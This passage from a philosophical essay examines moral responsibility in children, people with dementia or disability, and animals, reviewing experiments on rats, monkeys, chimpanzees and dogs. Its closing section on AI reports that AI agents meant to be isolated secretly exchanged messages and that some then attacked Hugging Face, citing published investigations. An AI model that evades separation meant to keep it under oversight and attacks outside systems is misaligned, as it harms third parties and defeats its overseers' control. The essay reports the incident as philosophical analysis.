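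A ten-year-old is no better at weighing reasons in London than in Edinburgh, so these laws can't all accurately reflect what children are able to do. They also serve other purposes. AzerNEWS's *Sweden votes to lower criminal responsibility age to 14* explains that Swedish gangs had been recruiting minors, sometimes because children were less likely to face ordinary criminal penalties. That may be a good reason to change the law, but it isn't evidence of whether 14-year-olds understand what they are doing. Vallentin reports that critics of the change think they don't.

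In 2026 the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, recommended raising the age of criminal responsibility there to 14. It called 14 a "developmentally informed threshold", but it also argued that prosecuting young children makes them more likely to offend again. If so, that is a reason to keep ten-year-olds out of court even if they fully understand right and wrong.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child relies more on capacities in *General comment No. 24* (2019). It urges countries to set the minimum age of criminal responsibility at 14 or higher, and notes that 14 is already the most common choice. The Committee says that the ability to reason abstractly is still developing at 12 and 13, so children of that age are unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or to follow criminal proceedings.

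The first half of this claim is too broad, because a 12-year-old who pushes a classmate down the stairs generally knows that it will hurt and that it is wrong. The Committee's additional point, that adolescents find it harder to control their impulses, is better supported.

Two boys were ten when they killed two-year-old James Bulger in 1993, and an English court convicted them of murder. The European Court of Human Rights later held that their trial had been unfair because they couldn't participate in it effectively, as The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility* explains. But they might have been unable to follow the trial and still have known, when they killed him, that what they were doing was terribly wrong.

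### Responsibility by degrees

The boy who broke the neighbour's window at four did it because he wanted to hear the noise. At seven he would know that the window belonged to someone who would be upset. At eleven he could probably work out that the noise would frighten the neighbour, although he might not stop to think of it with his friends cheering him on. At sixteen we would expect him to think of it anyway. He gradually recognises more of the reasons against throwing the stone and gets better at acting on them.

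These abilities also develop unevenly. At eleven, the boy may be almost as much to blame as an adult for punching his sister, but much less to blame for sharing an embarrassing photo of her, because he can't imagine how far it will spread or how long people will remember it. So whether an eleven-year-old is a responsible agent may depend on what he did.

The law handles this more crudely, by using age. The UN Committee recommends that children below the minimum age have no criminal responsibility, and that the law treat those between that age and 18 as less culpable than adults. Some countries instead use two ages, such as 7 and 14, and presume that a child between them is not responsible unless she is proven mature enough.

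Requiring a court to look at the individual child comes closer to the argument from sapience. But the Committee opposes it because it has found that courts with so much discretion end up discriminating. I think both positions are reasonable. The philosophical question is what a particular child understood, but a legislator also has to consider how judges will use their discretion.

### Insanity, dementia and disability

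For adults, English law looks at capacities more directly. In 1843 a jury found Daniel M'Naghten, who had killed the prime minister's private secretary, not guilty on the ground of insanity. Justia's *M'Naghten's Case* records that the House of Lords debated the verdict and then asked the judges to explain the law. They replied that a jury should presume every man to be sane and to have enough reason to be responsible for his crimes. To overcome that presumption, a defendant must show that a disease of the mind had affected his reasoning so badly that he didn't know what he was doing, or didn't know that it was wrong.

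The M'Naghten test excuses a man who attacks his brother while convinced that he is chopping wood, because he doesn't know what he is doing. It also excuses a man who knows that he is stabbing his brother but is too ill to know that it is wrong. The test is still part of English law, and Mental Health Law Online's *M'Naghten's case [1843] UKHL J16* (2022) lists a case from 2022 that cites it.

The test covers only half of what responsibility seems to require. It depends on what the defendant knew and not on whether he could control himself, so a compulsive thief who recognises every reason to leave the money in the till would have no defence under it. John Jay College's *The Insanity Defense, Part I* reports a related criticism, that some people who are insane still know the difference between right and wrong. The test is also all or nothing, although a person can partly understand what he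 is doing.

Dementia shows that someone can lose responsibility as well as gain it. Suppose a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease walks off with another resident's handbag because she thinks it is hers. She isn't to blame, because she made an honest mistake. But unlike most people who make one, she may no longer be able to understand the correction, even if someone waits for a better moment to explain it.

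Now suppose she cheated her brother out of his inheritance thirty years earlier. Her illness doesn't mean she was innocent then, and he may reasonably still think she wronged him. But she can't explain what she did, and punishing her would be cruel because she wouldn't know what it was for. Whether a person was to blame depends on her capacities when she acted, even if she has since lost the ones she would need for it to make sense to confront her.

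Intellectual disability needs similar care. Someone with a very severe disability may never be able to recognise a moral reason, and nobody should blame her for anything. But a man who can't manage his money may know that he shouldn't hit people. If his family excused everything he did because of his diagnosis, they would be treating him as a problem to manage, and would probably fail to credit him when he was kind.

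### Belonging to a responsible kind

Most people think that babies and adults with severe disabilities matter just as much as anyone else, even though they aren't sapient. One way to explain this is that they belong to a kind whose members normally are. McKeown quotes the philosopher Matthew Liao, who bases their rights on "belonging to the kind of beings that typically have the relevant attributes". The argument goes roughly like this:

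1. Normal adult humans have full moral status because they are sapient.
2. Any being that belongs to a kind whose normal adults are sapient has the same status as those adults.
3. Babies and people with severe intellectual disabilities belong to such a kind.
4. So they have full moral status.

This argument doesn't unfairly favour our own species, because a Trisolaran baby would have full moral status too. But the second premise is open to challenge. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* asks why the abilities of other members of a species should raise the status of someone who lacks them. It also discusses Jeff McMahan's "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. If full moral status required belonging to a sapient kind, the superchimp couldn't have it, which seems wrong. My version of the argument avoids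 that result because it treats belonging to a sapient kind as only one way of having full status.

Even if the argument succeeds, the same reasoning can't be right about blame, because it would make a baby guilty of pulling her sister's hair. Our protectiveness towards babies isn't the only reason we reject this conclusion, since we also don't think she deserves moral credit for letting go, even though praise wouldn't hurt her.

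Moral status differs from blame because a being doesn't have to do anything to have moral status. If a baby has a right not to be hurt, other people have a duty not to hurt her, even while she is asleep. Blame is a judgment about how someone used the abilities she had. Her parents' ability to understand reasons doesn't help us decide whether she ignored one, because she could only ignore a reason she was able to recognise.

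The baby will probably be able to understand in ten years why pulling hair is wrong, but that doesn't make her blameworthy now, just as a medical student who will one day be a surgeon isn't at fault for failing to operate on someone yesterday. Being a chimpanzee wouldn't excuse the superchimp either. If it stole a child's lunch, knowing that the child would go hungry, it would be about as blameworthy as a ten-year-old who did the same, even if no other chimpanzee could be blameworthy at all.

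When we seem to judge people by their kind, we are using what most people of their age can do as evidence of what they can do. We tell a teenager that he is old enough to know better, and we expect a stranger to understand, without testing her first, that she shouldn't push in front of us in a queue. The judges in M'Naghten's case did the same when they told juries to presume a defendant sane. We give up the presumption when we learn that the stranger has dementia, although she is still as human as before.

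### Material and origin

If species matters only as evidence, the next question is whether a being's material or origin matters. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles that address this question for moral status. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that produces these. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

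They compare caring about what a being is made of to caring about skin colour. Under the principle, if a computer were conscious and functioned as a person does, being made of silicon wouldn't lower its moral status. The principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious or function that way.

The principle about material seems at least as plausible for responsibility. Surgeons might replace a damaged part of a woman's brain with an electronic device that does exactly the same job, so that she goes on thinking and feeling as before. If she later lies to a friend, the fact that some of her reasoning took place in silicon doesn't excuse her. She could be excused if she didn't know or couldn't help it, but the device affects neither. Someone who believes that responsibility requires feeling, and that only living tissue can feel, can still accept the principle, because it applies only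 to beings with the same experience.

McKeown thinks philosophers pay too little attention to bodies. In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, a man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system spread across many computers, and is devastated to learn that she is in love with hundreds of other people. McKeown argues that what the two owe each other depends partly on their physical differences, since Samantha can do things that no human body allows. These differences might affect whether she has betrayed Theodore, or whether she could have known how much she would hurt him. But they would affect how we judge her by changing what she could do and understand, which is consistent with the view that what an agent is made of doesn't matter in itself.

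On the principle about origin, Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other. They add that how a being is created can matter indirectly. If a procedure caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the missing brain would affect the child's status, but only as much as if it had arisen naturally.

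Responsibility depends on the past in a way that moral status doesn't, so two beings can be exactly alike now and differ in what they are responsible for. The drunk driver in the earlier example is to blame for hitting a cyclist. Another driver, equally drunk, would not be to blame for doing the same if somebody had secretly put vodka in her orange juice. Yet at the moment of the crash the two may function in the same way and have the same experiences, and they certainly have the same moral status.

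This doesn't show that it matters whether a being was born or built, since both drivers were born. But Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition might seem to count against some beings that weren't born. Suppose a machine produced an exact copy of the angry man, with apparent memories of his life, and the copy threw a stone a minute later. The copy would have had no chance to take responsibility for how he makes decisions, so Fischer and Ravizza would presumably say he wasn't yet responsible. That is hard to believe, because he would see the same reasons against throwing the stone as the original man and be just as able to act on them.

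Even if they are right, the copy's problem is that he has no history, not that a machine made him. The clerk whom the surgeon altered overnight was born in the ordinary way, yet he has much the same problem.

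## Do other animals act for moral reasons?

If "only humans are sapient" means that nobody has found other sapient beings yet, other animals are the obvious place to look for a counterexample. People have long told stories about loyal dogs and jealous monkeys, and in the past twenty-five years psychologists have tested several of the abilities these stories suggest. The results are hard to interpret because an animal can do something good for a reason that isn't moral. For example, a dog that drags a child out of a river may be worried about the child, or it may just like fetching things from water.

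A responsible adult has at least four abilities that an experiment could look for in an animal. She changes her mind when the evidence changes. She cares about what happens to other people, so their pain can give her a reason to act. She objects when someone breaks a rule, even if she loses nothing. She can ask whether her own reasons for acting are good. An animal could have some of these abilities without the others, and philosophers disagree about which ones it would need to act for moral reasons.

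### Three arguments for human uniqueness

Immanuel Kant thought that the ability to think of oneself as "I" sets humans apart from every other creature on earth. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian philosopher, explains why this ability might matter to morality. Suppose a woman's brother forgets her birthday and she wants to send him a cruel message. She can notice her anger and ask whether it is a good reason to send the message. Korsgaard thinks that only humans face this kind of question. She writes that a lower animal's attention "is fixed on the world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*). A dog sees a rival and wants to bite it. Another desire, such as fear, may stop the dog, but the dog never considers whether wanting to bite is a reason to bite.

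Korsgaard thinks people answer the question by relying on a description of themselves that they value, such as being a good sister. If a dog can't ask the question, its bite isn't a bad answer, and there seems to be nothing to blame the dog for. As with Frankfurt's second-order volitions, people needn't reflect every time they act, as long as they can.

Charles Darwin agreed that only humans are moral beings, but for a different reason. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if its intellect became about as powerful as ours. He gave the example of a swallow that abandons her chicks in autumn because her urge to migrate is temporarily stronger than her urge to feed them. Once she reaches the south, that urge is gone. Darwin thought she would then feel terrible remorse if she could not help picturing her chicks dying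 of cold. In his view, she doesn't because her mind isn't active enough to keep bringing the picture back.

Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think other animals could do this, so he didn't call it moral when a dog rescued a child. But he thought human minds differ from other animals' minds in degree, not in kind. If he was right, we should expect to find parts of a conscience in other species, whereas Korsgaard's account suggests a sharper break between humans and other animals.

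The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that humans differ from other apes in having a sense of obligation, and that it began when early humans had to find food together or starve. Two people who agree to hunt a deer form a "we", and each expects both to do their part. If one wanders off to pick berries, the other is frustrated, but she also protests, and he can see that her protest is fair because he would have said the same to her. Later, according to Tomasello, humans extended this attitude from pairs of partners to the norms of a whole group. He accepts that great apes are clever and can be kind to their friends and relatives, but he doesn't think they feel they owe each other anything.

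In a 2011 experiment that supports his view, he and his colleagues gave pairs of three-year-olds and pairs of chimpanzees a task that left one partner with more rewards than the other. The children shared more equally when they had worked together for the rewards than when they had found them. Working together made no such difference for the chimpanzees.

An animal that lived alone could pass Korsgaard's test by stepping back from its own impulses, but only an animal with partners could pass Tomasello's. His account is closer to the social sense of sapience, which requires a sapient being to be answerable to others.

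### Kindness without reflection

The American philosopher Steve Sapontzis argued in *Morals, Reason, and Animals* (1987) that animals can be virtuous even if they aren't full moral agents. We often judge what people do by their motives, and we call a man kind if he helps a stranger because he can't bear to see her suffer, even if he has no theory of kindness. If a dog helps from the same motive, Sapontzis saw no good reason not to call it kind too. But his evidence that animals have such motives came largely from anecdotes, and people who tell stories about heroic dogs seldom know what other motives the dog might have had.

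Mark Rowlands developed a similar idea more carefully in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012). Two elephants that researchers watched in Kenya in 2003 can illustrate it. Eleanor, the leader of one family, collapsed. Grace, from a different family, used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet, and when Eleanor fell again, Grace stayed with her and kept trying. If Grace did this because Eleanor's distress upset her, Rowlands would say that she acted for a moral reason, because that distress is what made it good to help. Grace wouldn't also need to think that she ought to help.

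Rowlands calls an animal like this a moral subject but not a moral agent, because it can't examine its reasons. He concludes that it isn't responsible for what it does, so Grace wouldn't deserve blame if she walked past another fallen elephant.

Someone who agrees with Korsgaard will say that an animal that can't reflect has no control over its motives, so those motives can't be its reasons. Rowlands replies that reflection doesn't provide this control either. When the angry sister asks herself whether to send the message, she may decide not to because she loves her brother. But that love is also a motive, and if she doesn't have to step back from it, it is unclear why she had to step back from her anger. Frankfurt's theory has much the same problem with desires about desires.

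This is a good argument against treating reflection as magic, but reflection may still do something useful. When the sister stops to think, she may remember that her brother spent the week in hospital, which she knew but wasn't thinking about while she typed. Someone who can reflect can look for reasons that her present feelings leave out, while a creature that can't reflect has to act on whatever reasons it is already attending to.

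### Rats that open the door

Rowlands's claim depends partly on whether animals are moved by each other's distress. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, investigated this by putting a free rat in an arena where its cagemate of two weeks was trapped in a plastic tube. The tube's door could be opened from the outside, but nobody had taught the free rat how. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *The Bonds of Empathy* (2012), 23 of 30 rats freed their companions.

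*Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* reports that free rats opened tubes holding a trapped cagemate but not tubes that were empty or contained an object, so they weren't just curious about the door. They went on freeing their cagemates even when the two couldn't meet afterwards. When a second tube held chocolate, the free rats opened both tubes and usually left some of the chocolate for their companion.

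These results are evidence that rats care about each other, or at least about rats they know. They don't show whether rats follow norms or examine their reasons. The behaviour also has possible explanations other than caring. A free rat may want company, or it may dislike the trapped rat's alarm and open the door to stop it, as a man might turn off a neighbour's car alarm without caring about the neighbour.

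Later studies give some support to both sides. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door before trapping a cagemate behind it. The rats then opened it more often and more quickly when a cagemate was trapped than when the tube was empty. But *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had repeatedly freed a companion kept opening the box when it was empty. If door-opening can become a habit, habit may partly explain why the rats in 2011 kept freeing cagemates they couldn't meet.

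*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) found that rats also freed strangers, but only those of a strain they knew. A rat that had never lived with the other strain left its members in the tube. After sharing a cage with one of them, it would free strangers of that strain.

People also tend to help those who seem familiar, so the same tendency in rats doesn't show that they lack moral motives. But a nurse who realises she has been spending more time with patients who remind her of her own family can decide to change her rounds, whereas a rat treated the other strain better only after somebody moved it to a different cage.

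### Cucumbers and grapes

A famous 2003 experiment seemed to show that monkeys object to unfair treatment. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal taught five female capuchin monkeys to swap a token for food. When two monkeys in neighbouring cages both received cucumber, they usually accepted it. But when one received a grape for the same token, the other often refused to trade or rejected her cucumber, sometimes throwing it at the experimenter. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later studies that reported similar behaviour in macaques, chimpanzees and tamarins.

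If the capuchin was objecting to unfair treatment, her behaviour is evidence that she enforces a norm, at least on her own behalf. But she may have lost interest in cucumber simply because she saw a grape, and this could happen even if no other monkey got the grape. We can separate the two explanations by varying whether another monkey gets it.

| What the monkey sees before she receives cucumber | If she objects to unequal pay | If she is disappointed |
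|---|---|---|
| The other monkey gets cucumber, and there is no grape | She accepts | She accepts |
| The other monkey gets a grape | She refuses more often | She refuses more often |
| The experimenter holds up a grape, but both monkeys get cucumber | She accepts | She refuses more often |
| The experimenter puts a grape in an empty cage | She accepts | She refuses more often |

Individual studies have given conflicting answers, partly because most tested only a few animals. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) therefore pooled and analysed the original data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and more than 60,000 trials.

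Animals refused food slightly more often when a partner did better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They were clearly more likely to refuse when they could see better food. Once the better food was in view, it made almost no difference whether a partner got it. We would expect this if the animals were disappointed, but we can't tell whether they were disappointed with the food or with the human who could have given them something nicer.

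The analysis doesn't rule out that some animals object to unequal rewards. It included only 43 capuchins, and the estimate for them is too uncertain to exclude a modest effect. It also left out the studies of dogs, which have often reported that dogs object to unequal treatment. Those studies usually count how many times a dog obeys a command before it gives up. But the 2003 experiment is now weak evidence that monkeys have a sense of fairness.

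Even if the effect turned out to be real, it would show less than the video of an angry capuchin suggests. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that a monkey who refuses cucumber makes the inequality worse, because her neighbour keeps the grape and she gets nothing. People in experiments of this kind can usually refuse an unfair offer in a way that costs the other person money too. Disliking getting less than others is also different from thinking that everyone should get the same. A boy who complains only when his sister has the bigger slice of cake probably hasn't understood what is wrong with unequal slices. A monkey who objected to receiving the grape when her neighbour got cucumber would be better evidence that monkeys care about equal treatment.

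### Punishing a thief

People object to wrongs done to strangers, which is one of the clearest signs that they care about a rule and not only about their own losses. P. F. Strawson called this reaction indignation, as distinct from resentment at wrongs done to oneself. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, looked for the same behaviour in chimpanzees.

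National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* describes an experiment in which one chimpanzee, the thief, could pull a rope to drag food away from another, the victim. A third could then pull a different rope to open a trapdoor and drop the stolen food out of the thief's reach. The third chimpanzee could never get the food itself, so its only reason to interfere was to punish the thief.

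Some of the chimpanzees opened the trapdoor, but no more often after a theft than after a human experimenter had taken the victim's food away. A bystander's kinship with the victim made no difference, and neither did its dominance, although dominant chimpanzees often break up fights in the wild. Chimpanzees will punish a thief who steals from them, as *Human and nonhuman norms* notes, so they seem to have something like resentment but not indignation.

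One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that opening the trapdoor didn't return the food to the victim, so a chimpanzee that felt sorry for her had little motive to open it. *Human and nonhuman norms* also mentions reports of "policing", in which a chimpanzee or pigtailed macaque steps into a quarrel between others without taking sides. These animals might care about the rules of their group, or they might want some peace and quiet. A later paper, *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model*, claims to have found something similar in rats.

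A study of human babies suggests that this kind of punishment has less to do with responsibility than it might seem. *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 120 eight-month-olds, who watched characters on a screen, some of which behaved badly towards others. When a baby looked at a character, a stone fell and crushed it. The babies learned to look more at the characters that had misbehaved.

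If these babies were punishing wrongdoers, a being can enforce a norm long before anyone could fairly blame it for breaking one. We also shouldn't assume that a responsible being must want to punish strangers, since a very gentle person might never want to and would still be to blame if she stole her neighbour's lunch. The chimpanzee study is evidence of a difference between us and our closest relatives, but it isn't enough to show that only humans can be responsible.

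### Jethro bites too hard

Most of these experiments look for some ability inside the animal. In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi argues that we should look instead at how animals treat each other. Following Strawson, Behdadi thinks that an individual is a moral agent if it takes part in a practice in which members expect things of each other, react when someone falls short, and respond to those reactions. Behdadi argues that play among dogs, wolves and their relatives is such a practice.

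A dog starts a game by lowering its front legs and keeping its rear in the air, a posture called a play bow. During the game, larger dogs bite less hard than they could, and may roll over and let a weaker partner win. Dogs bow more when the play becomes rougher, apparently to show that they are still playing. Other dogs avoid or chase away a dog that keeps biting too hard, or that bows and then attacks. They are more tolerant of puppies, much as we are of small children.

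Behdadi describes two dogs, Jethro and Zeke. When Jethro bit too hard, Zeke stopped playing. Jethro then bowed, and they resumed their game. Behdadi interprets this as Zeke asking for an explanation and Jethro telling him that he hadn't meant to hurt him.

Dogs can't put this into words, but Behdadi points out that people often don't either. If someone shoves you in a cafeteria queue, you may ask for a reason by saying "ouch" and glaring at him, and he may give you one by raising his hands and looking surprised.

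This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that blame always takes the form of a conversation. But the man in the queue could add that someone had pushed him, and you could check whether that was true. We know what his raised hands mean because he could say more. Dogs also use Jethro's bow to start a game, so he may only have been asking Zeke to resume theirs.

Behdadi also argues that dogs and wolves have internalized the rules and don't follow them only out of fear. A large dog has little to fear from a small one, yet serious fights are rare when they play. This is evidence that fear isn't the whole explanation. But the large dog may hold back because it enjoys the game and has learned that biting too hard ends it. In that case, it doesn't care about the rule for its own sake.

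Behdadi supports the comparison by arguing that play in dogs and blame in humans evolved to serve the same function. Wolves and humans both live in groups, divide tasks and share food, so both need ways to keep the peace. If they solved this problem with the same abilities, such as noticing norms and reacting to violations, the resemblance is unlikely to be superficial. The argument is plausible, but two species can solve the same problem in different ways, and ants cooperate in large groups without apologising.

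Even if Behdadi is right about the dogs, taking part in a practice may not be enough to make a dog responsible, since a practice might treat its members as blameworthy when they couldn't have known better. Behdadi acknowledges this objection, but replies that people don't meet the usual standard very well either. Much of what we do is automatic, and the reasons we give afterwards are often not the ones that moved us. This shows that people reflect less often than they think, but they are still able to reflect, as when the angry sister is persuaded to delete her message.

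Behdadi's argument is most convincing if we limit what the dog is responsible for. Jethro can tell when he has hurt Zeke, he has some control over how hard he bites, and Zeke's reaction can change what he does next. Perhaps that is enough to make Jethro responsible to Zeke, in a small way, for a bad bite. The dog that broke the neighbour's window had no idea that windows belong to people, so it was not responsible to the neighbour. Behdadi leaves open how much the agency that dogs show with each other should matter to how humans hold each other responsible.

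### Knowing what you don't know

Korsgaard's argument depends on the fourth ability, assessing one's own reasons. This is difficult to test in a creature that can't tell us what it is thinking, but Robert Hampton tested something related in "Rhesus monkeys know when they remember" (2001). He showed each of two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether it could pick the same picture from a group of four. Before the test appeared, the monkey could usually choose to skip it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and skipping the test earned an ordinary food pellet. A monkey would therefore do best by taking the test only when it remembered the picture.

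Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not skip. When Hampton showed no picture at the start, so they had nothing to remember, they usually skipped the test. They had to decide before they saw the four pictures, so they couldn't have been avoiding tests that looked hard.

The monkeys therefore seem to have had some access to the state of their own memory, though they may not have been thinking about it. People can feel hungry without forming any opinion about their stomachs, and a weak memory might likewise produce a feeling that a monkey learns to connect with the safer choice. The evidence also comes from only two monkeys. Still, if a monkey can act on how well it remembers something, Korsgaard's remark that a lower animal's attention is fixed on the world looks less secure.

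In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues hid food from chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and gave them clues of different strengths about where it was. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes five experiments, each with 15 to 23 animals.

In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee might hear food rattle in one box, choose that box, and then see food in another. The chimpanzees usually switched to the second box, and seeing food is better evidence than hearing a rattle. When the clues came in the opposite order, they usually kept their first choice, so they weren't just following the most recent clue. In another experiment, they were more likely to change their minds after a new kind of clue than after the experimenter shook the same box again, which told them nothing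 new.

All of this shows that chimpanzees respond to evidence, but it doesn't yet show that they assess how good it is. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* explains the difference with the example of someone who thinks there are tomatoes in the pantry, looks, and finds none. She changes her mind at once, without thinking about how good her evidence was. If she instead learned that her memory was unreliable, she would have less reason to think the tomatoes were there, but no evidence that they were gone.

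The last experiment tested evidence of this second kind. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. Then the experimenter took out a stone, so the noise was no longer a good reason to expect food. In a comparison condition, he took out a leaf, which couldn't have made the noise. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research, also describes a visual version, in which the chimpanzee saw what looked like food behind blurry glass and the experimenter then revealed that it was a picture of an apple. In both versions, the 22 chimpanzees were much more likely to switch to the other box when he had undermined their evidence.

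Jan Engelmann, one of the scientists, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that this behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. I think a simpler explanation deserves more attention. A chimpanzee that knows stones rattle can conclude that the stone made the noise and that there is now no particular reason to expect an apple. This takes an impressive grasp of cause and effect, but the chimpanzee could be thinking only about stones and boxes, without thinking about its own reasons.

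The same explanation could account for the experiment with the picture and glass. But people may often respond to misleading evidence this way too, so it would be unfair to call the chimpanzees unreflective for it.

Other species have done less well on a related but harder test. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, some people reliably showed two-year-old children, dogs and pigs where a reward was, while others were wrong half the time. The study then tested whether the children and animals trusted the unreliable people less when those people gave a new kind of signal. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, none of the three groups did. Since the children would probably have learned to do so within a few years, failing the test at two is weak evidence about what a species can do. But the result does suggest that assessing evidence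 is a separate ability from responding to it, and develops later.

Even on the most generous interpretation, the chimpanzee results are not enough to refute Korsgaard, who is concerned with whether a creature can ask if a desire is a good reason to act. The chimpanzees revised their beliefs about where the food was, but they never had to ask whether wanting it was a good reason to act. Similarly, a burglar who discovers that the jewels are in a different drawer can rationally revise his beliefs without asking whether his desire for them is a good reason to steal them.

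Another study in the same talk comes a little closer to Tomasello's concerns. A chimpanzee chose a box and then saw a competitor choose a different one. The chimpanzee was more likely to give up its choice if only the competitor had seen evidence. The chimpanzees were treating another animal as someone who might know better, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker than in the other experiments. But they didn't ask the competitor for its reasons. Alex the parrot, though skilled with number words, never asked Pepperberg to justify her use of them either. Hanna Schleihauf, who worked on the research with chimpanzees, told Scientific American that giving and asking for reasons is what makes humans special, and Brandom would agree.

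### Moved by a moral reason, but not to blame

Rowlands thinks that an animal can act for a moral reason without being responsible. Kantians will say that the animal isn't acting for a moral reason at all. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, partly agrees, and argues that the animals Rowlands calls moral subjects respond to moral reasons without acting for them. But Ring also thinks that Rowlands is wrong to deny that animals can be responsible. On Ring's view, Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can even aim at, and so asks too much of a responsible agent.

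Small children are a good test of Rowlands's claim, because we know more about how they develop. A two-year-old who sees a baby crying may bring him her teddy bear. We naturally say that she did it because he was sad, and that it was kind of her. But she is too young for us to resent her if she pulls his hair the next morning. We already treat some human beings as moved by moral reasons but not yet responsible, so it would be strange to rule this out for elephants.

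Rowlands still has to explain why the combination is possible. Imagine a rat that knows how to open both tubes and is upset by its cagemate's distress, but eats all the chocolate before letting the other rat out. It seems to have recognised a moral reason, and it has acted on that reason before. The rat seems to resemble the clerk who took money from the till although he could see that it belonged to someone else.

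The difference is that the clerk could have restrained his greed by thinking about the owner, remembering how it felt when someone stole from him, or walking home to avoid temptation. As far as we know, the rat could only do whatever it wanted most at that moment. It could have helped sooner if it had been less hungry or more upset, but it couldn't give its companion's distress more weight by thinking about it. This is why the ability to reflect matters to blame, even though Rowlands is right that kindness doesn't require it.

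His distinction works well for rats, but it is less clear for chimpanzees, which may have some ability to assess their reasons. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues against the idea that a being becomes a moral agent by crossing a single threshold. That fits what we know about children. If a boy's responsibility can grow between four and sixteen, a chimpanzee might have a little responsibility and never gain more.

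Johannsen (2019), in *Are some animals also moral agents?*, thinks we should consider the consequences before accepting that animals are moral agents. Orcas eat seals, and chimpanzees hunt and eat other animals. If it seems wrong to blame them, he says, we should hesitate to call them moral agents, although we might call them partial agents. This test isn't quite fair, because an orca needs to eat, and that would be a decent excuse even for an agent that understood what it was doing.

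A harder case comes from Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall and her colleagues learned in the 1970s that a chimpanzee called Passion and her daughter Pom were seizing other females' babies and eating them. The mothers fought back, so Passion almost certainly noticed that they objected. She also had other food. The other chimpanzees had reason to fear her and perhaps resented her, in whatever way chimpanzees can.

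It still seems doubtful that Passion was to blame. The experiments give us good reason to think that a chimpanzee can weigh evidence about where food is, and that it will retaliate against another that steals from it. They don't show that it can treat another mother's distress as a reason against doing something it badly wants to do. If Passion lacked that ability, she was in much the same position as JoJo, the dictator's son, except that a bad upbringing wasn't the cause. But the evidence that chimpanzees lack it is mostly an absence of successful tests, and a chimpanzee that could recognise such a reason might have some responsibility for ignoring it.

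If any one of the four abilities is enough for sapience, the claim that only humans are sapient is too strong. Chimpanzees respond to evidence, rats probably care about at least some other rats, and many animals punish those who harm them. But no experiment has found an animal of another species that uses these abilities together, by asking whether what it wants to do to someone else is justified. Humans are therefore the only animals we have clearly identified as morally responsible, but we can't conclude that no other animal could be.

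Combining two earlier experiments could get closer to the question. Suppose a chimpanzee sees its neighbour apparently steal its food and punishes the neighbour by opening the trapdoor. The experimenter then reveals that he took the food himself. Chimpanzees can give up a belief when they learn that their evidence was misleading. If they also tried to make peace with the neighbour, and did so more often than after punishing a real thief, that would be some evidence that they can recognise mistakes in their actions as well as in their beliefs.

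## Do current AI systems respond to reasons in the way responsibility requires?

An animal can't tell us why it did something, so psychologists have to work out its reasons from its behaviour. Language models will generate reasons for almost anything, but it is hard to find out whether those reasons had any effect on what they did.

This matters more now that people use models to do things as well as to talk. Language model agents in late 2026 can write and run programs, search the internet, and work on one task for days. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave tens of thousands of agents a set of computer-security tasks. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began to divide up work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its own findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI,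 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On the same day METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had let METR's investigators read about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they did it.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a responsible agent must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on at least some reasons. Working towards a goal for days is not enough. When an agent explains why it did something, the reasons it gives must also be the ones it acted on. An agent can hardly answer for a choice if it has no commitments that outlast the conversation.

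### Recognising moral reasons

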